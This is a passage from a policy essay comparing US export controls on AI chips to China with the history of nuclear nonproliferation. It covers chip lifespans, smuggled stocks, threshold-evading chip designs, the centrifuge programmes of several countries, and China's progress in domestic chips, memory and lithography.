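Supporters of tight controls argue that chips are the one important input to AI that China cannot get in quantity. China has the engineers and the electricity, which is why Rush Doshi, a former China official at the National Security Council, called the H200 decision "possibly decisive in the AI race", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). McGuire would sell China no AI chips. He argues that without the controls China would build some of the largest data centres in the world. He also thinks the promised safeguards are worthless, because the likeliest buyers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, have ties to the Chinese military and nobody can check what they do with the chips.

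David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when the policy changed, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than pushing China to build its own. The strongest evidence for this is that most AI developers already use software tools that work with Nvidia's chips, whereas Huawei's chips depend on a different platform, and switching is slow and expensive. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) therefore argues that there is a limited time in which sales could keep Chinese developers "on the hook". Nvidia, which has billions of dollars at stake, has lobbied for the same position.

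Beijing's behaviour is the main problem for this argument. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales policy does not seem to be slowing China's push for its own chips, and that imports may temporarily supply computing power while domestic factories expand. If so, the United States would give up part of its lead now without getting the dependence it hoped for.

Much of the disagreement depends on how fast AI will improve. Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that if superintelligence is achievable, the United States should tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain, because a delay of a few years could give it a permanent advantage. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) accepts this reasoning but rejects its premise. It argued that progress had stalled, that models were becoming interchangeable, and that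 a blockade would therefore only cost American companies the world's largest chip market. Progress has not stalled since. McGuire notes that by December the National Security Agency and large technology companies were urging organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. On Brookings' own reasoning, that strengthens the case for controls.

#### Better algorithms

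Another objection is that clever engineering can make up for missing chips. Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but began to doubt them after DeepSeek produced an impressive model despite more than two years of restrictions. McGuire replied that the result hadn't surprised him. He said a skilled team could still build a good model with relatively few chips, but he expected the controls to hurt more as frontier models required more chips.

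A simple calculation shows what each of them has right. Call a country's chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms its effective computing power. Suppose that the leader has R times as much as the follower, and that both grow by a factor of g each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

t = ln R / ln g years.

ChinaTalk's figures suggest an R of about 6, if American developers can use all the chips that China cannot. If effective computing power grows fourfold a year, the follower is about 16 months behind. If better algorithms raise that growth to tenfold a year, the delay falls to about 9 months. So Mallaby is right that efficiency lets the follower reach any particular capability sooner.

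But the leader can use the better algorithms too, so R stays at 6. Faster growth also puts the follower further behind for each month of delay. A follower six months behind has half the leader's effective computing power if that power grows fourfold a year, and less than a third if it grows tenfold. Efficiency gains are therefore a strong argument against trying to keep China from ever having some capability, but a much weaker one against trying to keep it behind. They would also undermine the second policy if Chinese developers found methods that American developers could not copy. The gap that Mallaby describes is shorter than the formula predicts, which suggests that total chip stocks are a crude guide to how good the best models are. Developers can concentrate their chips on a few projects and learn from methods that others have published.

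#### Time to do what?

If export controls can only delay a rival, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, the value of the lead depends on how the leading country uses it. Mallaby doubts that a lead of three to six months matters much, because a country may gain or lose more time than that in adopting AI in its economy and armed forces. McGuire agrees that the speed of adoption matters, but thinks no advantage in adoption could make up for being 18 to 24 months behind. He adds that if two countries had equally good models, the one that adopted AI faster would be ahead.

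A short lead can still be useful for defence. If American models find weaknesses in common encryption first, a few months may be enough to replace the most important systems before a rival's models find the same weaknesses. But the lead helps only if someone replaces those systems in time. Stopping sales is not a plan in itself, and the AI Overwatch Act would at least require one by ordering the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

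### Terrorists and small hostile states

The nuclear goal of preventing possession makes more sense against a small hostile state. North Korea has no advanced chip industry that a ban could stimulate, and refusing to sell to it costs American companies almost nothing. Nobody argues for selling it chips to keep its programmers using Nvidia's technology. The January 2026 rule accordingly relaxed the policy only for buyers in China and Macau. Companies from the other countries under a US arms embargo still face a presumption of denial, wherever they operate. The House committee's version of the AI Overwatch Act named Russia, North Korea, Iran and Cuba alongside China.

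The aim is realistic for large clusters, which such states could not build without foreign chips, but not for the few servers needed to run a finished model. As China's chips improve, it could also sell them to states that the United States refuses to supply, and it has little reason to help enforce controls aimed mainly at China. The two goals therefore conflict, because the harder Washington tries to keep China behind, the more it needs China's help to keep chips from other states.

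Terrorist groups are a still harder case for export controls, because they can rent chips or use ordinary ones already in the country. A more useful precedent from nuclear policy is the guarding of existing material, which governments concentrate on because a terrorist group is very unlikely to enrich its own uranium. The AI equivalent would be to protect the unpublished weights of any model that could give serious help with a weapon, and to monitor who uses the model.

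## Fissile material lasts and chips age

Governments have to guard fissile material indefinitely because it hardly decays. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and plutonium-239 about 24,000 years. The metal can corrode, and plutonium slowly accumulates decay products, but a state with the right workshops can purify and recast the metal. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and still has thousands of warheads that contain it.

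A leak of fissile material is therefore permanent unless somebody removes or dilutes the material. Refusing later sales does not remove what a state already has. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, but it could do so only because the Kazakh government agreed.

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, is the exception. Weapon designers use a few grams of it to boost a warhead's yield, but it has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about 5.5 per cent decays each year. A country with boosted warheads has to keep refilling them, and the United States still makes tritium for this purpose in a power reactor in Tennessee. This need gives foreign suppliers little leverage, because a state can make tritium from lithium in its own reactor and a simple fission bomb works without any.

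### How fast chips wear out

Chips lose value because they wear out and because newer chips do the same work for less money and power. Wear is much slower than obsolescence, despite a widely repeated figure to the contrary.

When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Faulty processors caused 148 of them and faulty memory another 72. TrendForce describes a report that used these numbers to calculate an annual failure rate of about 9 per cent, or 27 per cent over three years. But *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, not dead chips. Most memory errors go away once the chip switches to a spare row of memory and restarts.

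A later Meta training job shows how different the two counts are. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a cluster of about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, 100 servers have 84 interruptions a year. If each interruption had killed a server, Meta would have lost most of the cluster within a year. Instead, the job spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training.

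*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the operators of Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois, replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4 and 0.8 per cent a year. Six replacements are too few to give a precise rate, and Delta's chips were busy only about half the time, less than a commercial owner would want. But even if the true rate were five times the H100 figure, about four-fifths of the chips would still work after five years.

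Older machines also lasted well. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set. Cloud companies have typically retired their Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, though according to Zeoli, chip failure was not the reason.

### The dispute over depreciation

Investors have been arguing about how long chips last because the answer affects reported profits. A company spreads the cost of its chips over their expected useful life, which for the big cloud companies is about six years. A longer assumed life means a smaller expense each year. Fortune (2025) reported that Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called stretching the assumed life "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". He estimates that the largest companies will understate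 depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

SpaceDaily reports that Burry thinks two or three years is a realistic life for a chip, and quotes an analyst's warning that chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years. But Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, cautions that old chips that still work do not prove the accounting is right, because a chip can run perfectly and still be economically obsolete.

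Rental prices show that a chip can lose most of its value and still be used. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and by September 2026 the price was between $1.02 and $1.58, according to Zeoli's figures. Running one costs only about $0.40 an hour, so its owner has reason to keep it on. Prices can recover when chips are scarce. One-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

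For export controls, a chip's resale value matters less than how long its owner keeps using it. An owner usually scraps a working chip because a better one could use the same space and electricity. A company under an embargo has less access to better chips, so it will probably keep using its old ones longer, including any that got past the controls.

### How fast newer chips overtake old ones

Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year. Rahman (2024) reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that energy efficiency has improved by about 40 per cent a year. If both trends hold for three years, a new chip will do the same work as today's for about 30 per cent of the price and 36 per cent of the electricity.

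Even so, a good design stays useful for the most demanding work for several years. Epoch AI examined when developers last used each chip to train one of the ten largest models of the time. For the five designs since the V100 that were no longer used this way, the median last use came 3.9 years after release. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Hopper first shipped three years earlier.

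A fixed stock of chips becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power mainly because the rest of the world keeps buying more. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and ChatGPT had just created a rush for chips. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

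### Three years in the life of a smuggled stock

Suppose that China held smuggled chips worth 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that no more arrived. This is close to the median estimate of 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the share after t years is

share = 3% / 2.5ᵗ.

The growth rate above is for new sales, but the formula uses the growth rate of total capacity. The two rates are nearly the same when sales have grown steadily for several years and few chips have been retired. As a check, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year.

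| End of year | World capacity (million H100e) | Smuggled stock (million H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 0.66 | 3% |
| 2026 | 55 | 0.66 | 1.2% |
| 2027 | 138 | 0.66 | 0.48% |
| 2028 | 344 | 0.66 | 0.19% |

After three years the share has fallen to about a sixteenth of its original size. If growth slowed to a doubling of capacity each year, the share would still fall to 0.38 per cent. Wear hardly affects the result, because at Delta's H100 replacement rate only about 2 per cent of the chips would fail in that time.

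To keep a 3 per cent share, smugglers would have to bring in about 1 million H100e in 2026, 2.5 million in 2027 and 6.2 million in 2028. Newer chips would make this somewhat easier, because each is equivalent to more than one H100, but smugglers would still need to move far more than they ever have.

The example's main omission is that old chips still run models well. The 660,000 H100e can do as many operations in 2028 as in 2025, and better algorithms make each operation more useful. If algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, in line with recent estimates, the same chips could do 27 times as much useful work by the end of 2028. So the stock can matter less each year in a race with the United States while becoming more dangerous in absolute terms.

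Old chips fall behind fastest in frontier training. The computing power used to train leading language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that continued for three years, the same cluster would need 125 times as long to complete a leading training run as it does now. Old chips also fall behind in running models, because recent designs have improved memory and links between chips as well as raw speed.

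### The A800, the H800 and the H20

Rapid progress also means that regulators must keep updating export rules for chips. A limit on chip performance goes out of date within a few years, whereas a 20 per cent limit on uranium enrichment means the same today as it did fifty years ago. Sellers can also design chips to fit just below a performance limit.

The October 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Within weeks Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same processing power but links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. A skilled developer can partly compensate for slower links by arranging the computation so that the chips exchange less data.

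In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test, which put the A800 and H800 under control. It kept the limit on TPP and added one on performance density (TPP divided by chip area), which was meant to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining several smaller chips. A chip could still avoid the licence requirement if its TPP was below 2,400 and its density below 3.2. The H20, which Nvidia began shipping in February 2024, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

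| Chip | Sold to China | Main change from the original | Estimated number sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | A100 with slower links | 121,000 |
| H800 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | H100 with slower links | 116,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | Hopper chip with much less processing power | 963,000 in 2024 alone |

The numbers are sums of quarterly estimates from Epoch AI. The sales were legal. Nvidia took a few weeks to four months to offer a new product after each rule, while the government took about a year to respond to each product.

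The H20 also showed that a chip can fall below a threshold and still be strong in an important respect. It counted as a weak chip under a rule based on TPP, but its memory bandwidth was about a fifth higher than the H100's, which suited it to running trained models. Running models then became a larger part of AI work, and in April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20.

Revising the rule stopped new sales of the H800 but did not affect the chips already in China. DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on H800s, fourteen months after the revision.

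IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examined another design for China, the B30A, which was expected to have half the processing power of Nvidia's top B300 at half the price. It would have exceeded the export threshold more than 18 times over, so selling it required a change of policy. The paper estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same total performance, so limiting the power of each chip does little if the buyer can afford more chips and connect them.

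Leaving a threshold unchanged causes a different problem. At the current rate of improvement, the price of a given level of chip performance falls by more than 90% in six years. A limit that covered only the most advanced chips in 2022 will therefore cover fairly ordinary ones by 2028, and officials will have to license many more harmless sales or raise the limit. The H200 rule partly avoids this by tying the volume of sales to American purchases, but its performance limits are still fixed.

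### Stopping the flow

A fixed stock of chips loses importance quickly, so suppliers can still set a rival back after a leak without finding and removing the old chips, at least when the aim is to preserve a lead.

The growth in world capacity also makes a lapse in controls damaging. Suppose the owner of the smuggled stock in the example gets nothing in 2026 and 2027, and its share falls to 0.48 per cent. If controls then fail for a year and it obtains 3 per cent of the new capacity sold in 2028, its share rises to 2 per cent by December. That single year would undo most of the effect of the previous two. A gap in the rules can have the same result as poor enforcement, so the government has to revise its thresholds about as quickly as sellers bring out new designs.

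## How long denial works before a country builds its own

A ban on sales loses much of its effect once the buyer can make an adequate replacement. Many countries reached that point with uranium centrifuges decades ago, and China is trying to reach it with AI chips. The nuclear record helps show how long this takes, although experts disagree about why some countries were slow.

### Twenty centrifuge programmes

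Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, based the 2014 study on the history of centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, the research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran. In a companion chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (Sokolski, 2014), Kemp reports that 17 of 20 countries that acquired centrifuges began with small, simple machines that export controls do little to restrict. Fourteen developed those machines far enough to make weapons material without foreign help.

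The simple centrifuge design came from the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists helped perfect it in 1953. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later rebuilt the machine in the United States, and the American government published his reports. Washington then persuaded Western laboratories to keep their centrifuge research secret, but it was too late. Within a decade nine countries had working programmes.

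The American and British groups that started in 1960 knew almost nothing about centrifuges, never had more than 15 technical staff each, and used the kind of tools found in a college machine shop. They had designs ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia took almost six years, the longest of any independent programme, but never had more than six people working on it. The average was 25 months, give or take 11.

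Mass production was easier still. Kemp estimates that 5,000 of these simple centrifuges could make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. An assembly line making 20 a day would finish them in 250 working days and need perhaps 15 to 30 workers, who would not have to be skilled. Britain hired milkmen to make parts for its first pilot plant. A German firm offered a similar centrifuge for $235 in about 1959, or roughly $1,800 in 2012 prices, so 5,000 would cost about $9 million, not counting the building, pipes and control systems.

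Export controls can do little to stop a country from building such a centrifuge. They cover finished rotor tubes, but a country can make its own from ordinary metal stock. They also cover the special power supplies that drive centrifuges at high speed, but British engineers used hi-fi amplifiers instead.

Kemp concludes that nearly all states can now build basic centrifuges without controlled imports. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp explains that the technologies needed for a bomb "have remained static" while countries' own industrial skills have kept growing. Kemp would keep the controls, which still make advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb harder, but would put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

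A once-secret American study supports much of this. Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964), in *Nth Power Evaluation*, judged that all the non-nuclear countries they covered could enrich uranium in a small centrifuge plant. But they expected the least industrial ones to need ready-made centrifuges and foreign advisers, and they recommended export controls for that reason. They also considered Zippe's original machine too poor to be practical, though Soviet plants had already shown otherwise. They estimated that a complete plant making 50 kilograms of uranium-235 a year would cost $43.5 million, or roughly $320 million in 2012 prices. That is far above Kemp's figures, even allowing for the larger output, but most governments could afford it.

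### Why so few countries succeeded

Kemp's average covers programmes that succeeded, so it measures how quickly a competent team can develop a centrifuge, not the chance that a particular government will assemble such a team and keep it on course.

At least half of the nuclear weapons projects that began after 1970 failed outright, and most of the others took far longer than planned, according to *Achieving nuclear ambitions* (Hymans, 2012). Hymans blames bad management. In his theory, as summarised in an ISSF roundtable, scientists do well in states where professional bureaucracies protect them from meddling leaders, and badly in states that run on personal patronage. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, ordered his generals to build a bomb, but they never delivered one. The Carnegie Endowment's review of the book describes China as the opposite case. Nie Rongzhen,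 who ran its bomb programme, had enough freedom to organise the scientists well, and they succeeded after about five years.

Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed for such reasons, and that technology controls can make bad management worse. A badly run laboratory may lose a year over a missing part that a well-run one could work around.

*Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (Montgomery, 2025) adds that access to technology can even slow a programme down. Pakistan dropped a simple centrifuge for the complicated European design that A.Q. Khan had stolen, and took six years to make it work. Iran and Libya bought the same design, with incomplete plans and some broken parts. None of the three countries got the designers' unwritten knowledge of why a part had to be a certain size or made of a certain metal. Foreign intelligence agencies could also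 track their purchases, and knowledge of the shared design later helped saboteurs.

Kemp agrees that Khan's help was often a hindrance, but takes this as evidence that the buyers would have done better alone. Montgomery points out that they bought from Khan because they lacked confidence in their own industry. If so, working alone was a less realistic option for them than Kemp's average suggests. Montgomery also calls the net effect of the centrifuge's spread a success for nonproliferation. That is hard to accept in the case of Pakistan, which used those centrifuges to enrich the uranium for its first bomb.

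For the same reasons, Montgomery expects newer technologies to change little. A 3D printer could make some centrifuge parts from a digital file, but the operator would still need skill, a good machine and special metal powders. Governments already control some of these powders, and an unusual order would be a warning. Montgomery found no evidence that 3D printing had made proliferation more likely. AI could help engineers design centrifuge parts, but it could also help analysts find the factories that make them. The essay's evidence on AI is its weakest part, because the pilot studies it cites date from about 2020 and AI systems have improved greatly since.

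### Iran outlasts the controls

Iran began work on centrifuges around 1985 and first produced reactor-grade uranium at its Natanz plant in 2006. The controls account for only part of those 21 years. Iran had also chosen a difficult design and suspended enrichment for a time while it negotiated with European governments. Still, Kemp accepts that early detection allowed other countries to obstruct Iran's purchases and delay its programme.

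The delay ended once Iran could make centrifuges itself. It tested a new centrifuge design in 2009 and had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. Jenkins describes technology controls as a hurdle that can only ever be temporary. The 2015 deal then limited Iran's enrichment until the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran expanded it again. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

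That material needs very little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. If the tails contain 10 per cent uranium-235, about 45 kilograms of the material and 75 SWU are enough to produce one bomb's worth of uranium at 90 per cent. That is only 1.4 per cent of the 5,360 SWU needed when starting from natural uranium. In principle, 100 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do this work in under a year, and the whole stock would yield nearly ten bombs' worth.

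Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the campaign. The 12 days of bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, with one possible exception, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day but have never seen it, and in November 2026 the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats think it may be in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

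A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). Iran has still not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the IAEA's board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

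Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's volume helps explain why bombing may not end a country's nuclear programme. Israel's 2007 strike ended Syria's reactor programme because Syria depended on North Korea and could not rebuild alone. But after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret centrifuge programme of its own. Kemp therefore expects force to fail against a home-grown programme unless it also kills most of the engineers. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but Iran had spent four decades training others.

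Domestic production also deprives other governments of the information they get from watching orders for parts. By 2013 North Korea was well on the way to making centrifuges without foreign supplies, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013), and reports of suspicious purchases had almost stopped. Montgomery is somewhat more hopeful about other methods of detection, noting that heat probably helped analysts find North Korea's secret plant at Kangson.

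### How many AI chips can China make?

China already makes AI chips, so foreign suppliers are now trying to limit how many it makes and how good they are. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, uses imported DUV machines to make processor dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. It was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2021. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that a chip in a Huawei phone was made with a more advanced SMIC process, though one still less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

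The yield was low at first. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of SMIC's dies for Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. An Ascend die covers roughly 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer, and at a 40 per cent yield about 32 of them work. The Ascend 910C needs two dies, so each wafer produces about 16 accelerators before any packaging losses.

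Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. At 16 chips per wafer, that would take about 3,100 wafers a month. SMIC's advanced lines can process many more, although phone chips also need some of that capacity. Low yield makes each chip expensive, but it does not by itself explain why Huawei makes so few.

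#### The dies from Taiwan

Huawei's sales also make Chinese factories look more capable than they are, because many Ascend chips contain dies that TSMC made in Taiwan. American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC traced it to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo. The US government added Sophgo to its list of restricted companies in January 2025.

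By then Huawei had built up a large stock of TSMC dies. Gregory Allen of CSIS put it at more than 2 million in March 2025, and SemiAnalysis later estimated 2.9 million. Allen also reported that about three-quarters of 910Cs survived packaging. On those figures, the stock was enough for between 750,000 and 1.1 million working accelerators, or roughly 570,000 to 830,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimated China's supply of home-made chips at 904,000 H100e. If that estimate includes accelerators built with TSMC dies, those accelerators could make up most of the total.

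These dies add as much to China's computing power as domestic ones would, but they are a one-off supply. A buyer obtained them by deceiving a foreign manufacturer, so they are not evidence that China has replaced it. An accurate measure of domestic progress would include only dies from SMIC and other Chinese fabs, and would continue after the Taiwanese stock had run out.

#### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has probably limited Huawei more than processor dies have. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024, just before the American ban, would supply at most 875,000 chips. The stocks of foreign dies and memory are therefore enough for similar numbers of chips, and Huawei may use up both at about the same time.

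CXMT, a maker of ordinary DRAM, is the main Chinese candidate to replace Samsung. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected it to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. CXMT planned to start making HBM3 in 2026, four years after SK hynix. Huawei also announced memory of its own design. The version intended for its early 2026 accelerator moves 1.6 terabytes a second, about half the H100's rate, so a chip that uses it will be slow at running large models.

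#### Lithography

Chinese fabs still depend on foreign lithography machines, but less completely than before. A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun making immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind that Chinese fabs can legally buy abroad. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were each due to receive at least one in 2026. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes this as a move towards limited commercial use.

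After the news, ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent in a day. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that commercial-scale Chinese production would not begin until the mid-2030s. That forecast could still prove right, because the first few machines are not commercial-scale production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China makes about five a year. At that rate, China would need 26 years to match the 131 immersion machines that ASML sold in 2025. Chinese fabs also have to find out whether the new machines are accurate and reliable enough to run all day.

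EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had made no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. According to James, it had still made no working chips by August 2026.

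A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, has since shown a separate prototype of an EUV light source, which is only one part of an EUV machine. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the company says 90 per cent of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts told Jo that the prototype performs far below commercial requirements, and they doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them suggested that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade other governments that restrictions are useless.

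ASML's history supports a cautious forecast. It delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006 and shipped a machine for high-volume production about 11 years later. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know that the method works and can study ASML's solutions. If they took half as long from their early 2025 prototype, they would have a production machine around mid-2030. But outsiders can miss progress altogether. American intelligence concluded in 1964 that China had no centrifuge technology, although China had begun its centrifuge programme three years earlier.

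Export controls mostly cover equipment and documents, but the Soviet design for the early centrifuge reached the West in the memories of returning prisoners. Hiring former ASML engineers for the Shenzhen prototype may likewise give China some of the unwritten knowledge that, as Montgomery notes, blueprints and devices usually leave out.

### A fixed standard and a moving one

A country that wants a bomb can copy a centrifuge from the 1960s because the enrichment a bomb requires has not changed since then, but a chip industry has to keep improving to avoid falling further behind the leading chipmakers.

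Suppose that a follower is L years behind and makes s years' worth of progress each calendar year. It reaches the leader's present standard in L/s years, but it catches a leader who keeps improving only after

t = L / (s − 1) years.

If the follower is five years behind and advances 1.5 times as fast as the leader, it matches the leader's current technology in a little over three years but takes ten to catch up. If it advances only 1.2 times as fast, it takes about four years to match the current technology and 25 to catch up. If it advances no faster than the leader, it never catches up.

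Huawei's plans show how far the standard has moved. The table uses the peak speeds Huawei announced in September 2025 for its future chips, converted to TPP. The 910C figure is approximate.

| Accelerator | Release | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 36,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026, planned | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Late 2027, planned | 16,000 |
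| Huawei Ascend 970 | Late 2028, planned | 32,000 |

On this schedule, Huawei would match the H100's speed five years after Nvidia released it. The Ascend 950 would be slower than the 910C by this measure, though Huawei expects it to handle some newer, shorter number formats better. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, so the supply of dies and HBM again becomes the constraint.

Low yields also hurt a chip industry more than frequent breakdowns hurt a small centrifuge plant, because the chip industry has to produce in bulk. But China does not have to make a profit on its accelerators. If the state considers the chips important enough, it can pay for wasteful production for a long time, so yields can be lower than an ordinary commercial market would allow.

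China has resources that no state seeking a bomb ever had. The third round of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. China also has a huge pool of engineers, and its chipmakers can sell to some of the world's largest technology companies. Iran built its centrifuge industry with a small fraction of that money and almost no civilian demand. Hymans treats China's bomb programme as a model of good management, but its chip programme has been less well run. A chip company in Wuhan with a planned investment of about 128 billion yuan collapsed without producing any commercial chips, and investigators detained several of the national fund's executives in 2022.

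These advantages make it likely that China will eventually master each step that suppliers now deny it. It would still need to make enough chips to reduce the American lead. Denial could do little more once a country had built its first working centrifuge, but suppliers would still have an advantage during the long expansion that followed a first Chinese EUV machine.

When denial stopped working against Iran, Israel and the United States used force. They have no comparable option against chip factories in China, a nuclear-armed great power. If China learns to make enough good chips, the United States can compete or negotiate with it, but cannot make it dependent on imported chips again.

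### Do the controls speed up replacement?

Jensen Huang called the chip controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own products faster. Montgomery raises the same possibility for nuclear-related technology. A ban can show buyers that an item is strategically valuable, while continued sales may keep them dependent and discourage them from inventing their own.

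China was trying to build its own chip industry before the October 2022 export controls. It set up its national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 it aimed to meet 70 per cent of its chip demand from domestic production within ten years. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips were on sale more than a year before the controls.

But the United States had imposed narrower restrictions before 2022, so that year is not a clean dividing line. In 2015 it stopped Intel from supplying processors for some Chinese supercomputers. A year later China had the world's fastest supercomputer, which used Chinese processors that engineers had begun developing years before the ban. In 2019 the United States restricted Huawei, and at about the same time it pressed the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China. Some of China's effort between 2019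 and 2022 was therefore also a response to denial.

Europe's enrichment industry developed in a similar way. Kemp writes that the United States briefly stopped taking orders for enriched uranium in 1973, which convinced other countries that they needed their own supply. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had been working on centrifuges since about 1960, so the halt strengthened an existing effort.

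The controls made fabs more willing to buy Chinese equipment. A fab manager who can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk production on an untested local one. After 2022 foreign machines were often unavailable or risky to depend on, so local toolmakers gained the customers they needed to improve. James reports that they now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition. This is real growth, but KLA is a weak benchmark because it mainly sells inspection equipment. The first Chinese immersion DUV machines probably also reached fabs sooner because fab owners feared losing access to ASML.

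Denial has had the opposite effect on the chips themselves. In October 2020 Huawei released a phone whose main chip TSMC had made on its 5-nanometre process just before the American ban took full effect. More than five years later, SMIC's best process was still less dense than TSMC's had been. With access to TSMC, Huawei could have designed AI chips for the same factories that Nvidia uses. It would have put less pressure on SMIC to improve but had far more computing power in the meantime.

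The effect of an export control depends on what it denies. Banning finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while banning chipmaking machines makes it harder for them to serve that market. Banning chips while selling plenty of machines would most help China replace foreign chips with its own, and for a while American and allied policy came close to that. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, as its fabs bought DUV machines while they still could, and those machines now make the chips that compete with Nvidia's.

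## Picking out illicit buyers in a mass market

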